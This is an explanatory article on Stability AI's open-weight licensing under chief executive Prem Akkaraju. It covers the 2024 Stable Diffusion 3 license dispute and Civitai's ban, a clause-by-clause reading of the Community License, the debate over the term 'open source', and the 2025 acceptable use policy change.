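# Prem Akkaraju, Open-Weight Licensing and the Stability AI Community License

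## The first Stable Diffusion 3 license and the backlash of June 2024

Prem Akkaraju, who had previously run the film visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive of Stability AI in June 2024. The London company develops generative AI models and is best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that produce images from written descriptions. Akkaraju arrived during a dispute over the license for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3 Medium), an image model the company had released on 12 June on terms that many of its users would not accept.

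By then, hobbyists had spent two years modifying earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and sharing the results. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, entire companies were built on those versions, some with millions of dollars in venture capital. The license for the next version would determine whether these users could move to it, and at what price.

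### Why weights are hard to charge for

Training an image model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's pictures fit their descriptions. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run and modify the model. SD3 Medium has 2 billion weights, few enough for the model to run on a consumer PC, which was a selling point in Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*.

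An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the license permits. "Open source" is a stricter term. Under the usual definition, maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, the license must let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. Journalists and Stability AI often used the term more loosely. In *Audio Generation Clear of Copyrights*, the education company DeepLearning.AI welcomed Stability AI's sound model Stable Audio Open but declined to call it open source because its license prohibited commercial use.

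Much of Stable Diffusion's appeal came from users' ability to modify it. They can make a fine-tune by training the model further on a small set of pictures, or they can make a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that has a similar effect but takes less computing power to train. People share both on Civitai, a website that became central to Stable Diffusion's popularity.

All this makes it hard to charge. OpenAI and Midjourney run their image models on their own servers, so they can meter use and close accounts. A company that has published its weights can't see how many images a user's copy produces or stop the copy from working when a subscription lapses. It can only use the license to ask certain users to pay, and then trust them or sue them. The results for Stability AI were poor. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) judged that the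 company had not earned enough from its open approach to cover its research costs, and cited reports that it was running out of cash and looking for a buyer.

### From free use to a subscription

The original Stable Diffusion was free to use. In a submission to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) described the 2022 release as subject to an "ethical use license". This was an Open Responsible AI License, which permits commercial use but forbids listed harmful uses. These restrictions meant the model was not strictly open source, but they rarely affected people who sold pictures or ran websites.

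In December 2023 Stability AI began charging for commercial use of its models. The Decoder described a three-tier membership in which personal use and research stayed free. A Professional tier at $20 a month covered commercial use by anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than 1 million active users. Larger businesses had to negotiate an Enterprise tier. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive, said the company would keep publishing its code and weights, and the fees were to pay for future models.

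Some of the terms that angered people in June 2024 were already in Stability AI's *FAQ for Non-Commercial and Professional Memberships*. The FAQ told members that they owned the images they generated and could build fine-tunes, but that their customers might also need a membership if they were to receive weights derived from the company's models. A member who stopped paying lost the right to sell any product containing such a model.

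### The terms of 12 June 2024

Stability AI offered the SD3 Medium weights free for non-commercial purposes such as academic research. Any commercial use required a separate paid license, according to *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the model card that accompanied the download, and downloaders had to tick a box to acknowledge this. Artists and small businesses could buy a Creator License from $20 a month if they had under $1 million in revenue, under $1 million in investment and under 1 million monthly users. Above any of those limits, they needed an Enterprise license.

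The Creator License kept the price and size limits of the old Professional tier, which it renamed, but added a cap on the number of images. On release day, the developer of Pony Diffusion, a popular fine-tune, reported in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7... I mean V6.9!* that the license allowed 6,000 images a month and that anything more required an Enterprise license. Users discussing the terms on the model's download page cited the same figure. Stability AI all but confirmed the cap in July, when it listed the end of restrictions on the number of media files among the improvements in its *License Update*.

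The limit of 6,000 images was tiny for a hosted service. One user pointed out that people generate ten images at a time to get one good one, and another doubted that Stability AI could count images made on private machines. Pony Diffusion was free to download, but its developer paid for the computing and for a free public image server partly by working with paid online services, which made the project commercial. The developer had asked for an Enterprise license as soon as Stability AI announced one and had received no reply. By then, Pony and its offshoots had overtaken the base model SDXL, Stability AI's 2023 release, in downloads on Civitai. The company was therefore ignoring one of the people who did most to make its models popular. The developer postponed the SD3-based version and continued with an interim one.

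juang3d, in *LIcense is too limiting*, a discussion on the download page, called the model useless for anything beyond university research and hobbies. Others took the company's side. One argued that $20 was less than businesses paid per employee for ChatGPT, and another that nobody could train such models without earning money from them. The most useful suggestion in juang3d's thread came from a critic, who proposed charging companies that sold access to SD3 as a service while letting individuals sell their own pictures for free. This would have put the bill where the company had some chance of collecting it.

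### How a picture could put a model under license

The most damaging objection concerned models trained on other models' images. The free license named on the model card was the Non-Commercial Research Community License. The version dated 6 December 2023 defined "derivative work" to include any model "based on or derived from the Model or the Model's output", but not the output itself (Stability AI, 2023). According to Diffusion Digest's *Open Model Initiative Takes Shape, PixArt Joins Forces with NVIDIA* (2024), Civitai's lawyers found that the Creator License also covered models derived from the output.

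Suppose an illustrator generates a hundred pictures with SD3 Medium and posts them online. She owns the pictures. Someone else, who has never downloaded SD3 Medium, fine-tunes the older SDXL on images from the web, including hers. Because his model derives in part from SD3 Medium's output, it is a derivative work of SD3 Medium under the license's definition, although it contains none of SD3 Medium's weights. If he wants to earn money with it, he may owe Stability AI a fee, and so may the people who download it from him.

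Stability AI would probably have struggled to collect from him. Part of the definition followed US copyright law, but the clause about outputs went further. Enforcing that clause would have depended mainly on agreement to the license, and he had not agreed to it. A platform such as Civitai was more exposed. If it hosted SD3 Medium, it would knowingly accept the terms, and it had no practical way to find out which of its users' other uploads had been trained partly on SD3 images.

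Some complaints about the license were wrong. Some users believed that generated images needed a license as derivative works, but the research license expressly excluded images from that category. 404 Media reported that Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the image-generation company Invoke, read the terms to mean that people who made fine-tunes would not own them. Under the research license they did own them, but ownership was of little use because they had to delete the fine-tunes if the agreement ended. The Creator License did not address who owned fine-tunes, according to Civitai's lawyers.

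### Civitai's ban

On 17 June Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, announced a temporary ban on all SD3 models and all models trained on SD3 images, which the license's clause on outputs might cover. In the notice, quoted by 404 Media, Maier wrote that the license gave Stability AI "too much power" over both kinds of model. He was less worried about the company as it stood than about a future owner of its rights, who could demand a year later that creators take their models down or pay large fees. Given the company's finances, this was plausible. A Civitai spokesperson said the site had paused both model sharing and image generation with SD3 until Stability AI clarified the terms.

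Diffusion Digest summarized further problems found in the legal review behind the ban. Anyone who downloaded SD3 or a derivative work needed a Stability AI membership, and a copy made for use inside Civitai's own image generator counted as a download. If Stability AI gave notice that a model allegedly infringed someone's rights, users had to stop using it, and Civitai would have to remove it. Stability AI could also change the agreement on its own, and the changes would take effect at the next 30-day renewal. This made the other terms hard to accept, because a creator might spend months training a model under terms guaranteed for at most 30 days.

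Civitai had meanwhile emailed Stability AI, and on 27 June it published screenshots of the correspondence. According to Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement*, the emails indicated that anyone who downloaded a derivative of SD3 also needed permission from Stability AI. This was consistent with the old membership FAQ, so it was unlikely to have been a mistake by whoever replied. Civitai kept the ban.

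Civitai could not avoid the problem by using the free license, which allowed people to post models for download but not to offer SD3 or its derivatives through a hosted service like Civitai's. By the end of June, Civitai, Invoke, the dataset nonprofit LAION and the team behind the ComfyUI interface had formed the Open Model Initiative to promote and support openly licensed models. At that point, the group had produced little beyond a chat server and a governance plan.

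### The malformed bodies

Users also ridiculed SD3 Medium's images, a complaint separate from the license. Stability AI had advertised realistic hands and faces, but users got mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and some asked whether the release was a joke. *New Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI-generated body horror* (2024), an Ars Technica article reposted by Creative Collaboration, opens with an image generated from a request for a girl lying in the grass.

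Many users blamed the company's removal of sexual images from the training data. Stability AI had described this filtering in its research paper in March. It had good reason to filter, because 404 Media had reported that the dataset behind earlier versions included more than a thousand verified instances of child sexual abuse material. Maier thought the filtering had damaged the model's grasp of anatomy, as he had argued about SDXL. That is plausible, but nobody had shown it. In July Stability AI acknowledged "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses and with words that were too rare in the training set, but didn't mention filtering. In its own early tests, the company had rated the model better than SDXL in most cases.

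A better license would not have fixed the malformed hands in SD3 Medium's images, but the complaints about the license and image quality did aggravate each other. Volunteers had trained away weaknesses in earlier Stable Diffusion models and shared the results, and they could have tried the same with SD3 Medium. The license discouraged them from trying, and Civitai's ban removed the obvious place to share their work.

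### The rescue and the new chief executive

Stability AI was short of money and had no permanent leader when it wrote these terms. It had raised $101 million in 2022 and was reportedly spending $8 million a month by late 2023. Mostaque left in March 2024, as did several of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion. Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte took over as joint chief executives. When SD3 Medium came out, Laforte promised TNW (2024) that the company would keep improving the model.

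On 25 June Stability AI announced new investment and named Akkaraju chief executive. ABC News' *AI image-generator startup Stability AI looks for reshoot with new CEO* reported that Sean Parker, the Napster co-founder and former president of Facebook, became chairman of the board. The other investors included former Google head Eric Schmidt, several venture capital firms and Akkaraju himself. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) relayed reports that the new investment came to $80 million and that suppliers, at the investors' urging, had agreed to forgive over $100 million of the company's debt and release it from $300 million in future spending commitments.

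Stability AI appointed Akkaraju thirteen days after releasing SD3 Medium and eight days after Civitai's ban. He promised more open models alongside work for large corporations. On 5 July the company replaced the disputed terms with the Community License. The new license dropped the fee for small businesses but still counted a model trained on another model's output as a derivative work (Stability AI, 2024).

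## The Community License of July 2024, clause by clause

Stability AI introduced the Community License in its *License Update*, a blog post with a section headed "We fixed the License". The company admitted that SD3 Medium had fallen short of users' expectations and that the commercial license had "caused some confusion and concern". That understated the reaction, since Civitai had banned the model. Stability AI promised a much better version within weeks, along with advice on fine-tuning. The post is signed "The Stability Team" rather than by Akkaraju, though he may well have approved it, since the company had announced him as chief executive ten days earlier.

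Under the Community License, researchers and hobbyists would still pay nothing, and neither would businesses with annual revenue up to $1 million. Stability AI also promised never to ask people to delete their images, fine-tunes or other derived products, even if they never paid. This applied as long as the license covered them and they did not break the law or clearly violate the terms. This promise mattered most because people had feared in June that they would spend months on a fine-tune and then lose it. How far they could rely on it depends on the contract.

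### The permissions and their conditions

By its terms, the license dated 5 July (Stability AI, 2024) binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses or distributes a model. It contains one grant of rights for research and non-commercial use and another for commercial use. Both let people use, copy, modify and distribute the models worldwide for free. Which grant applies depends on whether the user's main aim is commercial. A hobbyist's pictures and a company's trials of a model both count as non-commercial. Commercial use includes hosted services and a business's internal operations, so an advertising agency is a commercial user even if it only makes rough sketches that no client sees.

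Commercial users must register with Stability AI. In the post, the company had only asked them to fill in a short form, which made registration sound more optional than it is. Failing to register is a breach, and Stability AI can terminate the agreement for any breach. Someone who sells the occasional picture could easily miss the requirement.

The free license lasts until the user's annual revenue exceeds $1 million. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to the models and the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is any company that controls the user, is controlled by the user or is under the same control, where control means holding more than half the votes. A user who passes the limit must request an Enterprise license, which Stability AI can refuse at its sole discretion.

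Stability AI dropped the Creator License's limits on investment and monthly users, which made the rule simpler but produced odd results. For example, a startup with $50 million in venture capital and no sales can build its product on the models for free, while a family printing firm with revenue of $1.2 million has to negotiate before using them for a brochure.

The section on commercial use does not apply to a company that receives a model inside a licensee's finished product, so even a large customer of a small developer doesn't have to register or count its revenue. This removed an obstacle to selling software, since the old membership could have required such customers to join too. The drafting is clumsy because the same section contains the permission to use the model commercially, so read literally, the exemption could leave these customers without a license. Stability AI presumably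 meant only to excuse them from paying.

Anyone who distributes a model, a derivative work or a product that uses either must include a copy of the license and prominently display "Powered by Stability AI". They must also include a notice file, in which the maker of a fine-tune must describe the changes. Users own the fine-tunes they make, which the Creator License did not address. They also own their images as far as the law permits, a qualification included because a machine-made picture may have no copyright.

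Stability AI gives no assurance that the images don't infringe other people's rights. A user who sues the company, claiming that its models infringe the user's rights, loses the license on the day of filing. An illustrator who sues Stability AI for training its models on her work would therefore lose her license to use SD3 Medium.

### A studio crosses the limit

Suppose an animation studio earns $900,000 a year, of which $50,000 comes from a product that uses SD3 Medium. It has registered, displays the required credit and pays nothing. An investor who already controls an advertising firm with revenue of $400,000 then buys a majority of the studio. The two companies are now affiliates, and their combined revenue of $1.3 million ends the studio's free license at once, even though neither company exceeds the limit alone and the advertising firm has never used an image model.

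The contract provides no grace period. The studio must stop selling the product or get an Enterprise license, whose price Stability AI negotiates case by case. The studio is in a weak position because both sides know it has no license for further sales. If the investor had bought exactly half the votes, the purchase would not have made the companies affiliates, and the studio could have kept selling the product without paying for a license.

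The studio might argue about the timing, because the contract does not define "annual revenue". The term could refer to a calendar year, a financial year or the previous twelve months. It is also unclear whether money that the advertising firm earned before the purchase counts. More careful drafting could have avoided some of this ambiguity. For example, the license for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measures revenue over "any consecutive 12 months", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

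In the FAQ on its *Select a license* page, Stability AI congratulates businesses that pass $1 million and tells them to get in touch. It adds that turning away new enterprise customers would not fit its goal of making its models widely available. That is believable, since the company needs the money. But a future owner that competed with the studio might want to turn the studio away, and the contract would allow it.

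### Training other models

Under the license, nobody may use the models, derivative works or images to create or improve any "foundational generative AI model" other than Stability AI's own models and derivative works. The contract does not define "foundational", but in AI a foundation model is usually a large general-purpose model that others adapt. By that definition, someone who trained a new image model from scratch on a million SD3 images would appear to break the rule.

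Stability AI reads "foundational model" more narrowly. In September 2024, the FAQ on its *Self-Hosted Licenses* page defined one as a "new" architecture (the design of a model, before training sets its weights) derived from one of the company's models. The company excludes LoRAs, fine-tunes and even models that people retrain from scratch. The definition is odd when applied to images, since people don't usually derive a model's design from pictures, but it helps anyone making fine-tunes. Stability AI still used it in November 2026.

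The exception for derivative works makes the clause even harder to interpret. A new model trained on SD3 images would be a derivative work, so the ban would not apply to it. Taken literally, the exception cancels most of the ban. A court would probably look for a reading that gave the clause some purpose, but little in the text supports one.

### Where the post and the contract differ

When the agreement terminates, users must delete the models and any derivative works. This is mostly compatible with the promise in the post, because the termination clause lets Stability AI terminate only for breach, and the promise covered only people who followed the rules. However, the promise excluded users who "clearly violate" the terms, while the contract allows termination for any breach, however small. Someone who forgot to register could appeal to the post but would have no defense in the contract.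 The grants also call the licenses "revocable" without giving conditions. In its FAQ, the company says this means revocable for violations.

It is less clear what happens to a business that outgrows the free license. Passing $1 million ends "any licenses", but the duty to delete follows termination "of this Agreement". The agreement may continue without its licenses, in which case the studio could keep its fine-tune, unused, while it negotiated. Or the agreement may end with its licenses, in which case the studio would have to delete the fine-tune. The first reading seems better because the drafters used different words in the two clauses, but Stability AI could reasonably argue for the second. The post doesn't settle this, because its promise covers only people to whom the Community License applies. Images are safer than fine-tunes on both readings because the deletion clause doesn't mention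 outputs.

The license is unclear about whether most universities can use the models for research for free. Stability AI wrote in the post that organizations could keep using its models free for non-commercial purposes, and its FAQ promises free research use whatever an organization earns. But the contract appears to end even the non-commercial license at $1 million in revenue, and most universities have far more than that. The contract's introduction supports this strict reading, because it describes free access for people and organizations with revenue below the limit. A more lenient reading also has support, because the limit appears in the section on commercial use, which opens by making the commercial grant subject to the rest of that section. Stability AI probably intended the lenient reading. A university that had relied on the FAQ would have a good argument, although its lawyers might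 prefer to see the same assurance in the contract.

Stability AI kept the clause that had caused the most trouble in June, but did not mention it in the post. The clause covers models trained on another model's output, including fine-tunes and LoRAs. The man who fine-tuned SDXL on an illustrator's SD3 pictures has therefore still technically made a derivative work. If he earns less than $1 million, he no longer has to pay, but he is supposed to register before selling the model and to attach a license he may never have seen. A company with revenue of $5 million that trained on the same pictures might need an Enterprise license without knowing it.

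The clause is as hard to enforce as it was in June, since neither the man nor the company has clicked "I Accept". Stability AI might not be able to rely on copyright instead. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) points out that it is legally unsettled whether copyright applies to weights. If it doesn't, Stability AI would have to rely mainly on agreement to the contract, which is easier to prove for a registered business than for a stranger with a copy of the file.

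### Civitai lifts its ban

Civitai allowed SD3 models back after the new license appeared, but did not offer SD3 image generation on its own site. The license removed several obstacles that Civitai's lawyers had found. Hobbyists could share fine-tunes without anyone needing a paid membership, and users no longer had to stop using a model whenever Stability AI gave notice of an alleged infringement. The new license also dropped the clause that let the company change the agreement at each 30-day renewal.

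The Community License expressly treats hosted generation as commercial use, so a site with more than $1 million in annual revenue would need an Enterprise license to offer it. People uploading fine-tunes could qualify for free use even if the platform running those fine-tunes did not.

Justin Maier had worried about what a future owner of Stability AI's rights might do. The new license reduced that risk but did not remove it, because its terms depend partly on two web pages that the company can edit: the Acceptable Use Policy, which it changed in 2025, and the list of *Core Models*, which determines which models the license covers. The company may remove models from that list and promises only to notify users if it does. The license does not specify what would happen to existing fine-tunes of a removed model.

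### The dispute over "open source"

In the post, Stability AI also recommitted to its "core open source principles". It listed five, including friendliness to artists, clear license terms and regular communication with users. None is the freedom to use the work for any purpose. JLouisBiz, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, called the wording deceptive in *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License* and asked the company to stop using it. He did not object to a proprietary license as such.

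He was right about the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out discrimination against persons, groups or fields of use, and gives business as an example of a use that a license may not restrict. The $1 million limit excludes companies from free commercial use because of their size. The definition also requires that everyone who receives the software get the same rights without needing a further license, but a large company that downloads SD3 Medium needs one for commercial use.

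Meta's license for its language model Llama 2 limited commercial use by some companies and included an acceptable use policy. The Open Source Initiative had already found, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, that both features broke the Open Source Definition. It disputed Meta's use of the term "open source" but not its right to impose the restrictions. By the same reasoning, Stability AI's Acceptable Use Policy would disqualify the Community License even without the revenue limit.

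In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and that the developer release the training code and detailed information about the training data. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) named Stability AI among the companies that fell short, because of the $1 million rule. Removing the rule would not have been enough, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry records no published training code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a later model under the same license.

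Pamela Chestek, a board member of the Open Source Initiative, was harsher about such licenses in general. Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, reports that when asked about companies that claim to be open source while capping users or revenue, she accused them of "free-riding on the concept of open source" to extract value from software. Her criticism applies more to Stability AI's post than to its contract, which does not contain the words "open source". ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of software licenses, gives the contract the roughly accurate label "Proprietary Free".

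The name can have legal consequences in the European Union. Under the AI Act, developers of free and open-source general-purpose models can avoid some duties, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators. In guidelines on the act, the European Commission (2025) excluded licenses that require separate commercial terms for specific uses or extra licensing above a certain number of users. Under the guidelines, offering a model free for academic use but charging for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale, also counts as making money from it, which rules out the exemption. The Community License would almost certainly fail this test. The Commission tolerates proportionate safety restrictions more than the Open Source Initiative does, so an acceptable use policy alone might pass. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission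 will base its enforcement on them.

### The case for a revenue limit

Stability AI had very little money to train models. In its FAQ, the company argues that serving enterprise customers pays for further development and so benefits everyone who uses the models. A revenue limit fits that argument, because large companies have legal departments that read licenses, while charging people who work at home $20 a month annoys many of them and raises little. Moonshine AI's *Licenses* page has almost the same arrangement, with free use below $1 million in revenue and a negotiated license above it.

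JLouisBiz suggested dual licensing instead. Stability AI would release a basic model under a free software license and sell support, extra features or specialized models to companies. This would make the word "open" accurate, but a company satisfied with the basic model would have no reason to pay. The Open Source Initiative answers this kind of objection by saying that restrictions sacrifice long-term gains for short-term ones. Chestek similarly argued that open source works because people can adopt it without friction. Stable Diffusion's history supports her, since volunteers built so much on the early versions when they were free to use. But that adoption did not cover Stability AI's costs, which weakens the argument from the company's side.

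The Kimi K3 license sets a narrower limit, requiring a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models once they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million. One of Stability AI's critics proposed something close to this in June 2024. Such a limit would exempt the family printing firm, but Stability AI would lose fees from large companies that run the model for their own work, which are among the customers it wanted. As Willison notes, Moonshot AI consistently calls K3 "open weight" and does not claim that it is open source. Stability AI could have described its model the same way without changing its license.

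## Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the license in use, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Stability AI promised a much better version of SD3 Medium within weeks, but users waited until the autumn. On 22 October the company released Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion weights, and Large Turbo, a faster version that makes an image in only four steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 2.5 billion weights, followed on 29 October. These were the first Stable Diffusion models to launch under the Community License.

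Stability AI conceded again in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that SD3 Medium had fallen short. It wrote that "instead of a quick fix" it had listened to feedback and taken time to develop the model further. This doesn't explain why it had promised a new version within weeks, but the technical changes suggest more than a patch. Stability AI added query-key normalization, which limits the size of the numbers that determine how strongly parts of an image and its description influence each other. Training can become unstable if those numbers grow too large. The company could hardly have added this to the finished SD3 Medium without substantial retraining. It also changed the architecture of the new Medium model.

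Stability AI said the normalization made fine-tuning simpler. It admitted that because it had kept the models flexible, the same prompt could produce quite different pictures each time, and vague prompts gave less predictable results. That trade-off is reasonable for people who plan to train the model further, but not for someone who wants a good picture on the first attempt.

### An invitation to sell

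The announcement encouraged people to distribute and make money from their work "across the entire pipeline", including fine-tunes, LoRAs, applications and artwork. Four months earlier, the developer of Pony Diffusion had been unable to get an answer about an Enterprise license. Stability AI presented the invitation as part of its commitment to creators, but it also had a commercial reason. Volunteers' fine-tunes had made the earlier models popular. Under the Community License, a popular fine-tune can also bring in paying customers, because a large company needs an Enterprise license to run it.

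Stability AI summarized the license in three points: free non-commercial use, free commercial use below $1 million in annual revenue, and ownership of the generated images. It left out the requirements to register, display the "Powered by Stability AI" credit and follow the Acceptable Use Policy. A developer who read only the summary could easily have broken the license as soon as they began selling.

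Other companies' descriptions added to the confusion. SiliconANGLE's release-day report called the models open source, a label that the license's revenue limit rules out. NVIDIA's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, a page where developers can try the model, makes the license sound stricter than it is. It describes the model as ready for non-commercial use and sends commercial users to Stability AI's enterprise page, although a small business can download the weights and use them commercially for free. The page also mentions the license for Meta's Llama 2 and terms for Cosmos, one of NVIDIA's own models, which are presumably left over from a template.

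### A better model with few followers

Reviewers liked the new models more than SD3 Medium. Tom's Guide's *StabilityAI releases Stable Diffusion 3.5* reported improvements in realism, following prompts and rendering text. Stability AI claimed Large led the market in following prompts. It also said Medium, not counting the components that read the prompt, needed only 9.9 GB of graphics memory, which put it within reach of many home computers.

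The people who make and share fine-tunes were less interested. By July 2025 Civitai hosted only 563 LoRAs, merged models and other derivatives of Community License models for use in its image generator. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), these had "seen very limited use" there. This is better evidence than release-day reviews, although it excludes use on people's own machines.

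The license was probably not the main reason, since it was far more generous than the June 2024 terms. Stability AI had also lost time, and some of the people it most needed had begun to look elsewhere before it made its terms acceptable. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs, a company founded by former Stability AI researchers, had released its FLUX.1 image models, one of them under a standard open source license. The developer of Pony Diffusion eventually built version 7 on AuraFlow, which also had an open source license.

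### The ban on sexual content

Civitai's figures come from its response to a change in Stability AI's Acceptable Use Policy, a separate document on the company's website that the Community License requires users to follow. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective 31 July, prohibits sexually explicit content, a restriction that Civitai described as new.

The prohibition covers illegal pornography and intimate images of people who did not consent to them. It also covers any "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence", which includes legal pictures of imaginary adults. It probably allows a simple nude, but taken literally it would rule out a diagram for a sex education leaflet, since the section makes no exception for education, medicine or art.

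Stability AI gave no reason for the policy change beyond promoting "safe and responsible use". Other parts of the policy closely follow the EU AI Act's list of banned practices, such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases without consent. If the company added those parts in the same revision, a legal review may have prompted the revision. But the AI Act did not require a ban on legal adult images. Stability AI may have wanted to reassure corporate customers, who don't want their suppliers associated with pornography.

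### How a web page can change the terms of an old download

The license incorporates the policy "by reference", which makes the policy part of the contract without reprinting it. It defines the policy as the document at a particular web address, "as may be updated from time to time", so users agree to follow whatever version Stability AI currently publishes there.

Suppose a man downloaded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in November 2024 and trained a LoRA to draw explicit comics about imaginary adults. The LoRA still works after 31 July 2025, but if he draws another explicit page in August, he breaches the license, and Stability AI may terminate it. He would then have to delete the base model and the LoRA, including any version he uses only for landscapes.

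The pages he drew before the change are harder to classify because the license requires his use of images, as well as models, to comply with the policy. Publishing an old page in August could be a breach, even though he was allowed to draw it. Keeping it unpublished is probably safe, since the duty to delete doesn't cover images.

He would have some defense if he never heard about the change. California law governs the license, and in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) the federal appeals court that covers California refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms the company had only posted on its website. The judges reasoned that people don't have to keep checking a contract for changes. Stability AI could answer that its license warned users to expect updates. That might persuade a court if the user were a business that had registered and received an email, but a hobbyist who had downloaded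 a file and never returned to the website would have a better argument.

The licenses for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL forbid certain uses without keeping the power to change the list later. The list is printed in the license itself, so a user can read it once and know what it covers. Stability AI has since moved the list to a web page, which it can update when laws change or someone finds a new way to misuse a model. As a result, users who spend months on a fine-tune can't know what they will be allowed to do with the model afterward.

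### What Civitai removed

Civitai announced its response on 29 July, two days before the policy took effect. It said it had worked "right up to the deadline" to protect as much content as possible. On 30 July, it stopped offering Stability AI's Core Models, the models covered by the Community License, in its image generator. It also withdrew the 563 derivatives from the generator but left them available for download.

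Civitai removed all images rated R or higher made with the Core Models or their derivatives, fewer than 6,000 in total, and banned new ones. Uploaders had seven days to save copies.

Some of what Civitai did went beyond the policy. Stability AI still allowed ordinary pictures, so Civitai could have kept the models in its generator and blocked explicit requests. Few people used the models there, however, so a reliable filter may not have been worth building. Civitai also used its own age ratings to decide which images to remove, though the policy doesn't mention ratings. This was easier than checking thousands of pictures against a phrase like "relating to", but it may have removed some that Stability AI would have allowed.

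The downloads are a less clear case because a LoRA file contains no pictures. But the policy also prohibits using Stability AI's technology to "facilitate" sexual content, and a LoRA made for explicit comics has little other purpose. Civitai evidently judged that hosting such files was acceptable, or at least worth the risk.

The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or models derived from SDXL, so most of Civitai's users would have noticed little. It did affect SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, because SDXL Turbo is a Core Model. SDXL and SDXL Turbo therefore came under different rules on Civitai, and anyone who made a fine-tune had to know which one it was based on.

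### Models running at home

The policy expressly applies to people who run the weights on their own computers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts such policies with the lists of unsuitable uses in model cards, which are not legally binding. The policy therefore legally binds the man with the comics if he agreed to the license and the update is valid.

It is much less clear what Stability AI could do about him. Under the policy, the company can suspend or terminate access to its products and services, which matters to someone who pays to use its servers. But the man runs his own copy, so Stability AI would have to find out about the pictures, end his license, and sue him if he refused to delete the files. A lawsuit over private drawings would cost more than it could recover.

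Businesses must register and display "Powered by Stability AI", which makes those that comply easier to find. Enforcement is easier still against websites that host other people's work, because they have something to lose and can remove thousands of pictures at once. The policy probably changed what people could publish on large platforms much more than what they made at home.

### The license in late 2026

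In late November 2026, Stability AI's license page still gave the revenue limit as $1 million, and the company was still publishing its July 2025 policy. It also appears to have left its July 2024 contract unchanged. The changes recorded in 2026 concerned the license page's short list of models. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of companies' terms, found that Stable Audio 3.0 replaced Stable Audio Open on 21 May. Its later *Change record* (2026) describes an August edit that only reordered the list.

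That list names Stable Audio 3.0, the Stable Diffusion 3.5 suite, SDXL Turbo and the 3D model Stable Fast 3D. But the contract refers to the longer list of Core Models. In January 2026 that list contained about twenty models, including SD3 Medium and several for video and language, and Stability AI had not updated it for a year. The company offers other models for download under their own licenses instead of the Community License.

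Stability AI released the weights of only some of the models in Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music and sound models launched in May 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* reported that three of the four models were open-weight. The largest of these has 1.4 billion parameters. The company kept the weights of the 2.7-billion-parameter Large model private and offers it through online services or to companies with an enterprise license. Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Stable Audio 3* that the smaller models can run on consumer hardware, and they released the code for training them. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six minute tracks* reported that users also got instructions for making LoRAs from their own recordings.

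This differs from Stable Diffusion 3.5, where hobbyists could download the largest model too. The new arrangement solves part of the problem of charging for weights, because Stability AI can meter use of the Large model on a server or negotiate a price before handing over a copy. 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (October 2026) reported three more audio models and a music editing program, but mentioned no downloadable weights.

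The newest image models on the license page are still those of October 2024. Stability AI also sells image generation as a service. AWS's page *Stability AI* lists Stable Image Ultra, which draws on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and Stable Image Core, an enhanced version of SDXL. Neither service was on the January list of Core Models.

### What other developers offer

Someone choosing an open-weight image model can now avoid most of these questions. In August 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen-Image, a model with 20 billion parameters, under the Apache License 2.0, which the Open Source Initiative has approved. The license has no revenue limit, registration requirement or use policy, and its copyright grant is irrevocable. Anyone who distributes the model must include the license, keep existing notices and mark the files they change.

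Black Forest Labs released the small FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, which has 4 billion weights, under the Apache License in January 2026. Its much larger FLUX.2 [dev], released in November 2025, has a non-commercial license. People may use images made with the model commercially, but a business, however little it earns, needs a paid license to run the model in production.

| Model | License | Small business | Business with revenue above $1 million |
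|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Community License | Free, must register | Enterprise license |
| Qwen-Image | Apache 2.0 | Free | Free |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Apache 2.0 | Free | Free |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Non-commercial | Paid license | Paid license |

The family printing firm with revenue of $1.2 million could use Qwen-Image or FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, both under the Apache License, for its brochures without asking permission. A freelance illustrator would get better terms with Stability AI's model than with Black Forest Labs' larger one, and better terms still with either Apache-licensed model. The Apache License also does not extend to models that other people train on the generated images, so it avoids the problem that led to Civitai's first ban.

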